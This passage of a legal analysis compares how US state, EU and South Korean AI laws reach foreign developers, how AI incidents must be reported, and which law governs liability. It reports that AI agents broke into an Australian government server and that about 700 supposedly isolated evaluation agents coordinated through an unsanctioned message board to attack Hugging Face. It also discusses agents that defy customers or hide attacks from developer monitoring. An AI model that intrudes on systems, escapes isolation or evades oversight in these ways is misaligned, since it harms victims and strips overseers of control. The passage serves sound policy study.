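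There is a strong case that New York's law covers models available in the state. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it lets someone else use, modify or copy it, or build it into other software. This definition doesn't specify whether deployment happens where the developer acts or where the recipient gains access. But a model that thousands of New Yorkers can use is surely deployed at least partly in New York, and it would be strange if a law intended to protect the public did not apply because the servers were in Ireland. Publishing the weights online also counts as deployment there, since letting others copy the model is enough.

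The phrase "doing business" is too loose to match the statute. If a company sold advertising in New York but kept its only frontier model in California, the RAISE Act would not cover that model. The act would cover a company that trained a model at a data center near Buffalo, even if it sold the model only in Europe.

Coverage is harder to determine when access is indirect. Suppose the developer licenses its model only to a firm in Ohio, which sells New Yorkers an app that uses it. The developer made the model available to a third party in Ohio, so the argument that the model is "deployed" in New York is weaker, though one could still say that it is "operating" there in part. If the developer blocks New York users and one of them gets around the block, it is hard to argue that the developer made the model available there.

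The argument from availability is weaker for California and for most of the Illinois act, because those texts don't mention users in the state. A court would have to reach the same result through the presumption. Davis Wright Tremaine's claim about a national standard is best read as a prediction of what companies will do. The prediction is plausible, since the three states have about a fifth of the US population and few developers would give up those customers to avoid publishing a document.

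### The EU: placing a model on the market

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks. An AI system is something people use directly, such as a chatbot or an agent, and often contains a general-purpose model.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Article 3 defines placing on the market as the first time that anyone makes the model available there. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The preamble's examples include access through a programming interface, direct downloads and physical copies. The definition does not depend on where the processors and servers are located.

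The EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Openly published models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and attack. The act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's stricter duties and fall outside all three US laws.

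Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers requests from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Providers of openly published models need no representative unless the model has systemic risk. The requirement addresses a problem raised in *Timberlane*, that a regulator may be unable to make a company comply if it cannot reach it.

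The duties on model providers began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that placed a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to make it comply. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce these rules, so Ireland and Germany do not have to decide which of them has the closer connection with a model.

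A developer can avoid the EU's rules by keeping its model off the EU market. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution and use, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. It might be unable to perform a provider's duties, because the original developer holds most of the documentation.

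#### The separate rule for AI systems

Article 2 also covers providers and deployers of AI systems based outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union". This rule applies only to systems, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to models, which would greatly extend the act's reach over frontier developers. The preamble explains the rule's purpose with the example of a European company that could otherwise avoid the act by hiring a foreign contractor to run an AI system on its data abroad and send back the results.

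The preamble also refers to output that is *intended* for use in the EU. In the example, nobody intended the agent to do anything in Germany, and any records it took would have gone back to New York. A regulator could argue that the commands the agent sent to the hospital's computers were output "used" in the EU because they took effect there, but this stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. Even if the argument succeeded, it would extend the act to the New York customer's agent, and most of the act's duties for systems concern a list of high-risk uses. It would not show that the developer's model had been placed on the EU market.

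### South Korea: effects on the market or users

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026. Article 4 extends it to acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea, which resembles the effects test in antitrust law. The Act's reach is wider than that of the EU's rule for models because it can cover a developer that has placed nothing on the Korean market.

Article 32 requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights.

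A foreign company without a Korean address must appoint a domestic representative if it meets a size test, such as total annual revenue of one trillion won (roughly $700 million) or an average of a million Korean users a day. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has said it will generally not impose fines for at least the first year.

If the hospital in the example were in Seoul and the developer had no Korean customers, the act seems unlikely to apply. The hospital would not be a user, because nobody supplied it with an AI service. The act has a separate term, "affected persons", for people whose lives, safety or rights an AI service significantly affects, but Article 4 does not include it. The ministry would have to argue that an attack on one hospital affected the Korean market, which seems doubtful.

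### The laws compared

Each cell in the table shows whether the law would apply if that fact were the only connection between the state and a model or its developer. The answers for California and most of those for Illinois are predictions about how courts would use the presumption.

| Law | Headquarters | Training | Weights and inference | Users or customers | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Probably, at least for release duties | Unlikely |
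| New York, RAISE Act | Only if staff develop or use the model there | Yes | Yes, if the model runs there | Very probably | Arguable |
| Illinois, filing duty | Only if staff develop or use the model there | Yes | Yes, if the model runs there | Very probably | Arguable |
| Illinois, other duties | Probably | Arguable | Arguable | Probably | Unlikely |
| EU AI Act, models | No | No | No | Yes | No |
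| EU AI Act, systems | Yes, for a business using the system | No | No | Yes | Only if the output is used there |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Doubtful |

The "Arguable" entries for the victim in New York depend on the word "operating". An agent on a server in Ireland that takes control of a hospital's computers in Albany arguably operates partly in New York, though the legislature probably had ordinary use of the model in mind.

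### The example in December 2026 and from 2027

Suppose the developer is above both US thresholds and released its model in October 2026. On the example's facts, only California's law binds it in December 2026. It must have published a framework and be following it, and it must have issued a transparency report for the release. It must also send the state regular summaries of its internal-use assessments. Whether the break-in counts as a critical safety incident depends on definitions that the reporting rules share.

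The EU's model rules don't apply on those facts, because the developer runs the model in Ireland but supplies it to a business in New York. If the developer also sells access to customers in Europe, as most large American developers do, all the duties for models with systemic risk apply now. The model was released after August 2025, so there is no transition period, and the Commission could already impose a fine. The Korean act would apply if the model had Korean users, though probably without a fine before 2027.

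On January 1, 2027, New York's law begins to apply alongside California's because the customer is in New York. The developer must file its disclosure statement, pay its share of the costs, and follow a published framework. The framework it wrote for California should be enough. It owes New York no transparency report for the October release, because that duty arises only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, but the next major update will trigger it. If the developer also has customers in Illinois, it must file there from the same date, and the Illinois framework and audit duties begin in 2028. Texas and Delaware have no similar laws, so training and incorporation there add no duties.

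Moving the equipment would change almost none of this. If the developer had trained the model in New Mexico, the same laws would apply on the same dates. If it moved inference from Ireland to Canada, the EU rules would still depend on whether it had European customers. The amount of computing determines whether a law covers a model, but where that computing happens rarely matters. The equipment weights in the earlier experiment put Texas first and Ireland second, yet neither the place of training nor the place of inference creates any duty under these laws.

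New York is the main exception. Training or running a model at a New York data center would bring it under the RAISE Act even if the developer had no customers in the state. That developer could avoid the Act by moving the work to another state, but only if it also kept New Yorkers from using the model. For a company that sells everywhere, where it puts its data centers does not affect which of these laws it must obey.

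## Reporting one incident to several governments

After the break-in at the hospital, the developer has to work out which governments it must tell, and how quickly. Every statute that covers the developer creates a separate duty to report, often with a different recipient and deadline, and no rule like the closest-connection test reduces the number of reports.

### Who must report what, and by when

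The American deadlines below come from AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, specifies how many days they have.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
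|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovering the incident |
| New York | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
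| EU | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days from learning that the model was involved |

The code's reporting deadline depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. These deadlines apply even if the signatory only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. A developer that hasn't signed must still report, but it has more room to argue about what counts as undue delay.

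New York's 72-hour deadline was a political compromise. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened, but legislators won the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" wording. The wording may matter more than the number of days, because a developer that suspects an incident but hasn't confirmed it can argue that it has not yet "discovered" one under California's law, while New York's 72 hours may already have passed.

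All three US states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident puts anyone in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. The developer must then report to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, including police or public safety agencies with jurisdiction. The wording does not limit this to American authorities, so the German police could be the appropriate authority for an emergency at a German hospital. But the 24-hour rule covers only events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer that sees an agent about to endanger patients may have no duty to report it until someone is hurt.

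The three states ask for a short first report that gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later. The EU code requires more, including the victim, the chain of events and what the company has done in response. A signatory must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution.

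### What counts as an incident

The three US laws share one definition. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that materializes
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

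The EU's term is broader. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death or one badly damaged building is enough, without proof that the model was out of control.

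The Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, although the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. Under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in that has none of the consequences listed in the Act's definition.

### The hospital break-in under each law

Suppose all four laws are in force, the developer also has customers in Illinois and the EU, and it has signed the code. It learns of the break-in and its model's role in it on Monday, March 1, 2027. The reports it owes depend on details the original example left open.

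| What the agent did | California, New York and Illinois | EU, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Copied patient records; the hospital kept working | No report | Probably, by March 6 |
| Put the records system out of action for a week; nobody was hurt | No report | Probably by March 6, or by March 3 if the disruption was irreversible |
| Ignored the customer's instructions and caused an outage in which a patient died | New York and Illinois by March 4, California by March 16 | By March 6 |
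| Hid the attack from the developer's monitoring; nobody was hurt | The same dates, if this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably, by March 6 |

The plain break-in would produce no mandatory report in any of the three US states, because the agent copied records but didn't touch the weights, and no one died or was hurt. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so on the natural reading it "materializes" only when harm on that scale occurs. One could argue that any harm counts once a model has carried out the kind of unsupervised cyberattack the definition describes. The California State Assembly's committee analysis notes that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", which leaves open how much harm is needed. Neither California's nor New York's enacted text includes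 loss of property in the loss-of-control category, although Gluck's comparison of the two lists it there alongside death and injury. Including it would make many more break-ins reportable.

When a patient dies, the dispute shifts to control and causation. None of the three laws defines "loss of control". If an employee of the New York customer told the agent to get the records by any means, the agent did roughly what its user wanted, and the developer could argue that nobody lost control of it. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading the control of its "developer or user", which supports treating an agent's defiance of the customer as a loss of control, even though the developer could still have switched the agent off.

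Causation may take months to establish. After a ransomware attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital in 2020, a patient died when an ambulance had to take her to another city. Prosecutors investigated but could not prove that the attack had caused her death. A "reasonable belief" standard lets New York and Illinois receive reports of such a case before causation is established.

Deception counts only if the model directs it against the developer, so an agent that tricks a hospital clerk into revealing a password does not meet the test. An agent that disguises its requests so that the developer's misuse monitoring misses them comes closer, but the developer would still have to decide whether the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgment first, even though it has the most to lose from a report.

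The EU would probably receive a report in every version, because data protection law, which guards a fundamental right, covers a hospital's patient records. Article 55 requires the developer to report to the AI Office in Brussels, and to Germany's own authorities only "as appropriate". Germany might also learn about the break-in from the hospital, which would have to notify its data protection authority, normally within 72 hours of noticing the breach. If the hospital blocks the agent at the login page, the incident counts as a near miss under the code and requires no separate report.

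The New York customer owes no report under any of these rules, though it may be the first to notice that its agent has misbehaved. Signatories to the EU code agree to tell such customers how to report incidents. In the United States, the hospital could file a report itself. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that is open to the public as well as to developers. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

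### The Medicare breach

The Medicare breach is a real incident on which to test these rules. According to Information Age's timeline, the agent lacked a public model's usual safeguards and had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so it had no record of it until August. Its email to Services Australia arrived 83 days after the break-in.

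California's law was the only one of the three US statutes in force. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so the law covers it, assuming the model was above the computing threshold. But the company found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, nobody was hurt, and nothing published suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. The breach was therefore probably not a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would not have had to report it to California.

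It is less clear whether the EU's rules apply. The code treats versions of a marketed model with few or no safeguards as part of that model, so it could cover an internal agent if OpenAI sold a related version in Europe. The Act's definition does not require the harm to occur in the EU. But reading some non-public files on a statistics server may not be one of the harms the Act lists. If the five-day deadline did apply, the report was due in Brussels by August 17.

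Australia's reporting laws placed the duty on the victim. The Australian Signals Directorate explains that an organisation covered by the Privacy Act must report a breach of personal information that is likely to cause serious harm. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025) describes a similar duty for those responsible for critical infrastructure. Services Australia had not noticed the break-in, so it could not report it, and the agent had apparently taken no personal information. Australia, the state most affected, therefore had no clear right to be told by OpenAI. Kobie (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister thought the company had taken "way too long".

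A strict deadline would have shortened only part of the delay, because every deadline in the table starts when the developer learns of the incident, and up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. Under a 72-hour rule running from August 12, Canberra would have learned of the breach by August 15, about four weeks earlier than it did. To shorten the rest of the delay, a law would have to require developers to look for incidents. The EU code moves in that direction by having signatories check police reports, the media and incident databases.

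On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. Reuters wrote in The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) that reporting would become compulsory. But the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reporting would cover misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents involving agents. Without a threshold of death or injury, such a rule would have applied to the Medicare breach.

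### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, dates OpenAI's public disclosure to July 21. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

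California's definition comes much closer to covering this case because it includes a deception category. The agents were supposed to be isolated but found a way to cooperate, which looks like getting around the developer's controls. The exception for evaluations might not help OpenAI, because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and this one was meant to measure hacking skill. OpenAI could reply that the agents used a channel nobody had closed and did not deceive anyone, or that the episode did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the incident did qualify, a report was due within 15 days of discovery. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The state's first anonymized summary is due in January 2027.

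Which state was most affected is debatable, because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris. New York's reporting duty does not begin until January 1, 2027, so the state had no right to a report in July. France could have learned of the incident through Brussels if the EU's rules applied to the agents' model. Whether they did raises the same questions as the Medicare breach. OpenAI informed both governments anyway through its public announcement, but it could choose the announcement's timing and contents.

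None of the four laws requires a developer to tell the victim. A company in Hugging Face's position has to rely on its own monitoring, on data protection law or a contract, or on the developer's goodwill.

### Would one report be enough?

Developers object to filing the same facts with several governments. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI called for "harmonized" regulation and asked California to treat companies that had signed the EU code as meeting the state's requirements. The objection has some merit during an emergency, when engineers trying to contain an agent also have to help lawyers apply two definitions and several deadlines. Early reports may contradict each other as the facts change, and each copy may describe an unfixed weakness. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three US laws amount to a national standard but still advises companies to plan for the laws' different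 agencies.

Lawmakers have mostly answered that a government needs prompt information to protect its public. The findings in SB 53 give this as the reason for reporting, and New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the 72-hour rule as a protection that California lacks. Even where New York would accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, it requires a copy of the report at the same time. Sending the extra copies also looks like little work, because the three US laws require the same few facts and a developer could send one statement to all three states. Developers should also worry less about admitting fault, at least in the EU, where reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

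A rule requiring one report, to the state with the closest connection, would save some of this work, but the report would reach only one government, and often the wrong one. In the hospital example, the control weights pointed to California, which can question the developer's managers but cannot warn other German hospitals. The equipment weights pointed to Texas, which suffered no harm and whose officials could at best inspect a data center that finished training the model months ago. Irish officials might be able to have the servers stopped, and New York could investigate the customer.

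A state that receives a report may not have clear power to share it with a foreign government. California and Illinois may send reports to their legislatures, governors and state agencies and to the federal government, but neither list includes foreign governments. New York may share them with "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include Germany, but is not required to. If the Medicare breach had been reportable in California, the state could have known about it for weeks without any clear power to tell the Australian government.

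Reporting to the place of harm would have served Australia better, and the EU already does something similar for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. This regime is separate from Article 55, as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains. But if reporting to the place of harm were the only rule, it would hide patterns across countries. If one agent attacked hospitals in ten countries, each government would receive one report, and California might receive none about the model behind all the attacks.

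One form with several recipients would remove most of the duplication without these gaps. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of digital products in the EU have reported serious security incidents and actively exploited weaknesses under the Cyber Resilience Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that one platform delivers the first warning, due within 24 hours, to both a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. This was possible because one legislature could bind both recipients, whereas Australia, California and the EU would have to agree on a form and on who may see the completed reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has published a common reporting framework for AI incidents that could supply the form, and the European Commission says it tries to align its own reporting with that framework.

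A shared form would not help if no law required anyone to fill it in. Duplicate reporting is mostly a future burden, which developers expect from 2027, but the lack of a duty to notify Australia has already left its officials unaware of a security hole in a government server throughout the summer of 2026. Closing that gap would take broader definitions and a duty on the developer to notify the government of the place where the harm occurred.

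## Which law decides liability for harm

A developer can report the same break-in under four statutes, but a court deciding who pays for the damage can apply only one law to each issue. Courts have rules for choosing that law, as they do for contracts.

The traditional rule for torts is to apply the law of the place of the wrong. That place is unclear when a company acts in one state and causes damage in another. The first *Restatement*, of 1934, chose the state of the last event necessary to make the defendant liable. Injury comes after the conduct that causes it, so this meant the state of the injury, as an introductory note in *Excerpts from the 2nd Restatement* explains. Newer rules in Europe and the United States often lead to the same state, and differ mainly in how readily they let a court depart from it.

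### Europe: the law of the place of damage

Courts in the EU, except Denmark's, follow the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), known as Rome II. It covers claims that don't arise from a contract, and it can lead to the law of any country, inside the EU or not. Under the general rule in Article 4, a court proceeds in this order:

- It starts with the law of the country where the direct damage occurs, wherever the defendant acted.
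- If the defendant and the victim have their habitual residence in the same country, it applies that country's law instead.
- If the wrong is clearly and "manifestly more closely connected" with some other country, it applies the law of that country. An existing contract between the parties can supply such a connection.

The word "direct" excludes losses that result from the original damage. In *Florin Lazar v Allianz* (2015), a woman died in a road accident in Italy, and relatives, some of them from Romania, claimed for their own losses. The EU's Court of Justice treated those losses as indirect consequences of the accident, so Italian law governed. If a patient died because of the break-in at the German hospital, German law would likewise govern a claim by the patient's family in France.

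The regulation's preamble describes the place of damage as a fair balance between the two sides. Von Hein's *Forward to the Past* gives the economic reasoning. A defendant can usually anticipate that its acts may cause harm in another country, while a victim can rely on the legal standards of the place where it keeps its property and insure accordingly. This reasoning fits the hospital well but the developer less well, because nobody knew which country the agent would reach. However, Article 4 does not require the defendant to foresee the place of damage.

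Under Rome II, a court also does not have to locate the AI. Henckel (2023), in *Issues of conflicting laws*, considers this the main reason the existing rules work tolerably well for harm caused by AI systems. Purely digital damage can still be hard to locate. If the hospital kept its records on a cloud provider's computers in the Netherlands, the agent might never have touched a machine in Germany. Henckel suggests connecting damage to virtual assets with the victim's home or center of interests, which would still lead to German law. If the agent damaged hospitals in several countries, the court would apply each country's law to the damage there.

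Once a court has identified the governing law, Article 15 applies that law to nearly every issue in the claim, including who is liable, what defenses they have, how much they must pay, whether they are liable for someone else's acts, and when the claim expires.

Rome II excludes claims for violations of privacy and for defamation. If patients sued in Germany because the agent had exposed their records, Germany's own choice-of-law rules might therefore govern their claims. Those rules apply the law of the place where the defendant acted, unless the victim asks for the law of the place where the harm took effect. The patients could then choose between California and German law, which the hospital cannot do. EU data protection law may also apply directly to those claims.

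### When the model counts as a product

Article 5 of Rome II has a separate rule for damage caused by a product, which may soon cover most claims against AI developers. The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive applied to physical goods, and lawyers disagreed about how far it covered software. Its replacement expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Henckel, writing when the replacement was still a proposal, argues that Article 5 takes its definition of a product from the directive, so the wider definition will apply there too.

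The court first checks whether the two sides have their habitual residence in the same country. If they don't, it applies the first of these laws that is available:

1. the law of the victim's home country, if the product was on sale there
2. the law of the country where somebody acquired the product, if it was on sale there
3. the law of the country where the damage occurred, if the product was on sale there

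A manufacturer can have the law of its home country applied instead by showing that it could not reasonably have foreseen sales of this or a similar product in the country in question. The exception for a manifestly closer connection applies here too.

If the developer sells its model in Germany, German law governs the hospital's claim, as it would under Article 4. If it sells only in the United States, the result is odd. The hospital's home country drops out because the model was not on sale there. The customer acquired access in New York, where the model was on sale, so on a literal reading New York law governs a German hospital's claim, although the hospital acquired nothing. (The regulation treats each US state as a country for this purpose.)

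A court could avoid this by reading "acquired" to mean acquired by the victim. The place of damage would then not determine the law either, since the model was not on sale in Germany, and the regulation does not specify which law applies in that case. The court might return to the general rule and apply German law, or extend the foreseeability exception and apply the law of the developer's home, California. German law seems the better answer. Von Hein describes Article 5 as considerably friendlier to victims than Article 4, and it would be strange if a rule meant to help victims deprived one of its own country's law.

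Seven EU countries, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, use a 1973 Hague treaty on product liability instead of Article 5. Under the treaty, if a hospital was based in France and the damage occurred there, that would normally be enough for French law to govern its claim. The drafters did not have software in mind, but Henckel thinks covering AI would fit the treaty's spirit.

### Safety rules from the place of conduct

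Applying the law of the place of damage creates a problem for anyone who acted elsewhere and obeyed the rules there. A similar problem arises if two Germans rent a car in Ireland and crash. German law governs the passenger's claim against the driver because they share a home country, but a court would be wrong to call the driver careless for driving on the left, as Irish law requires.

Under Article 17 of Rome II, a court assessing the defendant's conduct must take account of the safety rules in force at the place and time of the event that gave rise to liability, "as a matter of fact and in so far as is appropriate". The preamble defines these rules as all regulations with any relation to safety and conduct. The judge treats a foreign rule as part of the circumstances in which the defendant acted, alongside what the defendant knew and what precautions were available, but still applies the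 governing law's standard of care.

Article 16, by contrast, lets a court apply its own state's overriding mandatory rules as law, whatever law governs the claim. In Germany, those include EU rules. This adds little when German law already governs, but if the product rule led to New York law, a German judge could still apply a German or EU safety rule of this kind. Rome I sometimes lets a court give effect to another country's overriding rules, but Rome II has no such provision. A German court hearing a claim about harm could therefore consider California's safety statute only as a fact.

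### The United States: one issue at a time

American courts began to abandon the place-of-wrong rule in 1963 with *Babcock v. Jackson*, in which a New York passenger was hurt in Ontario. The New York Court of Appeals borrowed a method it had already used for contracts and applied the law of the place with "the greatest concern with the specific issue". The issue was whether a passenger could sue her driver at all. This hardly concerned Ontario, so the court applied New York law.

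The court added that Ontario's interest would have been quite different if the dispute had been about how the driver was driving, and that it would then have been "almost unthinkable" to look for the rule anywhere else. Two judges dissented. They called terms such as "center of gravity" catchwords and asked what would happen if a car's passengers came from several states with different rules about suing a driver.

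Later cases turned the court's remark into a distinction between two kinds of rule. In *Edwards v Erie Coach Lines Co* (2011), the New York Court of Appeals defined conduct-regulating rules as those that govern conduct to prevent injuries, and loss-allocating rules as those that prohibit, assign or limit liability after an injury occurs. A speed limit regulates conduct, as would a duty to test an AI agent before release. A cap on damages allocates loss, as would a limit on what an AI developer must pay.

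*Edwards* also comes close to answering the dissenters' question. A bus carrying an Ontario women's hockey team hit a tractor-trailer parked beside a highway in New York, and four people died. Ontario law capped damages for pain and suffering at about $310,000, while New York law had no cap. The court compared each victim with each defendant separately. The bus companies came from Ontario, like the passengers, so Ontario's cap protected them. The trucking side came from Pennsylvania and had no connection with Ontario, so New York law applied. The dissenting judges called this absurd, because the trucking side had accepted only 10% of the blame and might end up paying more than the bus companies. A court following *Edwards* would compare the hospital separately with the developer and the customer, and might apply a different law to each.

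#### When conduct and injury are in different states

The judges in *Babcock* noted that conduct and injury had occurred in the same place, as they do in nearly all such cases. In the hospital example, they occur in different places. California has an interest in how developers behave there, and Germany has an interest in the safety of its hospitals.

Section 145 of the *Restatement (Second)* applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the occurrence and the parties on the issue in dispute, in light of the policies in section 6. The court considers the place of injury, the place of the conduct that caused it, the parties' homes and places of business, and the place where any relationship between them is centered. For personal injuries, section 146 presumes that the law of the place of injury governs unless another state has a more significant relationship on the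 issue. Under section 157, that law will usually set the standard of care as well. On the example's facts, the presumption therefore favors German law, including on the standard of care required of the Californian company.

Symeonides, an American conflicts scholar, argues in *Plaintiff's Choice of Law in Cross-Border Tort Conflicts* that victims of certain cross-border torts should be able to choose between the law of the state of conduct and that of the state of injury, and that this matches the results of most cases in the more than forty American jurisdictions that have abandoned the old rule. Similarly, the torts chapter of the draft *Restatement (Third)*, which the American Law Institute approved in May 2023, lets the victim request the law of the state of injury if injury there was objectively foreseeable, according to Symeonides (2024) in *The Torts Chapter of the Third Conflicts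 Restatement*.

For an AI agent, much would depend on what "foreseeable" means. The hospital could argue that an agent with internet access can foreseeably reach a computer in any country. The developer could answer that harm must be foreseeable in Germany specifically, not just somewhere. The hospital has the better argument if the developer knew that the agent could browse freely and did nothing to limit where it went. *The ALI Reporter* (2026) lists separate principles on civil liability for AI among the American Law Institute's current projects.

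### Australia: the place of the wrong, without exceptions

Australian courts still apply the traditional rule strictly. In *Renault v Zhang* (2002), a New South Wales resident who was hurt when a rented Renault crashed in New Caledonia sued the manufacturer in New South Wales. The High Court of Australia held that the law of the place of the wrong governs foreign torts, and declined to add a flexible exception like the one in Article 4.

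The applicable law then depends on where a court locates the wrong. Australian judges look for the place where, in substance, the cause of complaint arose, which is not always where the loss occurred. In *Voth v Manildra Flour Mills* (1990), an accountant in Missouri had allegedly given careless tax advice that cost Australian companies money, and the High Court placed the tort in Missouri.

If Australia sued over the Medicare breach, OpenAI could cite *Voth* and argue that any carelessness took place in California. Australia could reply that the wrong was the agent's intrusion into an Australian system, not the earlier decisions about testing. Australia's argument seems stronger, because in *Voth* only the financial loss occurred in Australia.

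### The hospital's claim in two courts

Suppose the developer released its model in October 2026, it also sells the model in Germany, and the agent disabled the hospital's records system on March 1, 2027. The hospital could sue in Germany or California, and its choice would affect which law applies.

| Issue | German court | California court |
|---|---|---|
| Was the developer careless? | German law | Probably California law |
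| Breach of California's SB 53 | A fact that the judge considers | Evidence, and possibly a presumption of carelessness |
| Breach of New York's RAISE Act | Little weight | Possibly evidence |
| Punitive damages | Not available | Possible |

#### In Germany

EU rules on jurisdiction mostly leave suits against companies from outside the EU to national law, and Henckel criticizes the AI Act for not filling this gap. German procedural law lets a victim sue where a wrong took effect, so the hospital can probably sue in Germany. It would have to sue the companies rather than the agent. Von Hein considers whether an AI system could be one of the "other bodies" whose liability Rome II covers, but the German text of the regulation suggests a narrower meaning, and von Hein thinks other legislation should settle questions of legal personality.

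German law governs the claims against both companies. Neither is based in Germany, so the common-residence exception does not apply. The developer's terms with its customer do not change this, because Rome II lets parties choose the law for a tort only if the choice does not prejudice third parties' rights, and the hospital is a third party.

Under section 823 of the German Civil Code, a person who carelessly damages another's property must pay compensation. The hospital has a fairly good case if the agent disabled the hospital's system, and a weaker one if the agent only copied records, because German law generally doesn't compensate a purely financial loss caused by carelessness.

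The German judge would ask what a careful developer would have done, and Article 17 would make California's rules relevant. The hospital might allege that the developer released the model without adequate testing. The testing and the release decision took place in California, where SB 53 was in force. If the developer had published a framework promising to test for unsupervised cyberattacks and then skipped the test, that breach would be strong evidence of carelessness, since the developer wrote the promise itself. Publishing a transparency report a week late would also breach SB 53, but it would be very weak evidence because the delay didn't cause the break-in.

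Complying with SB 53, which prescribes no particular test, would not be a defense. A German judge could accept that the developer had followed it and still find that a careful company would have done more. Article 17 requires the judge to take account of California's rules only as far as is appropriate. A German hospital had no influence over California's legislature, which is a reason to let a German court second-guess the developer, even though developers may think that unfair.

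New York's RAISE Act would carry less weight. It took effect after the release, so it could be relevant only to later failures, such as poor monitoring of the agent. Article 17 also refers to the rules at the place of the event, and the developer's monitoring staff are probably in California. The customer ran its agent from New York, but the Act imposes no duties on the customer.

The EU's AI Act carries more weight in a German court than either American statute because it is part of the law the court applies. The developer sells in Germany, so the Act covers its model, and the judge could use the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks as a legal standard. It is less clear that breaching the Act would by itself entitle the hospital to damages. Henckel notes that the Commission's proposal for the Act gave individuals no rights of their own and set up no system of private enforcement.

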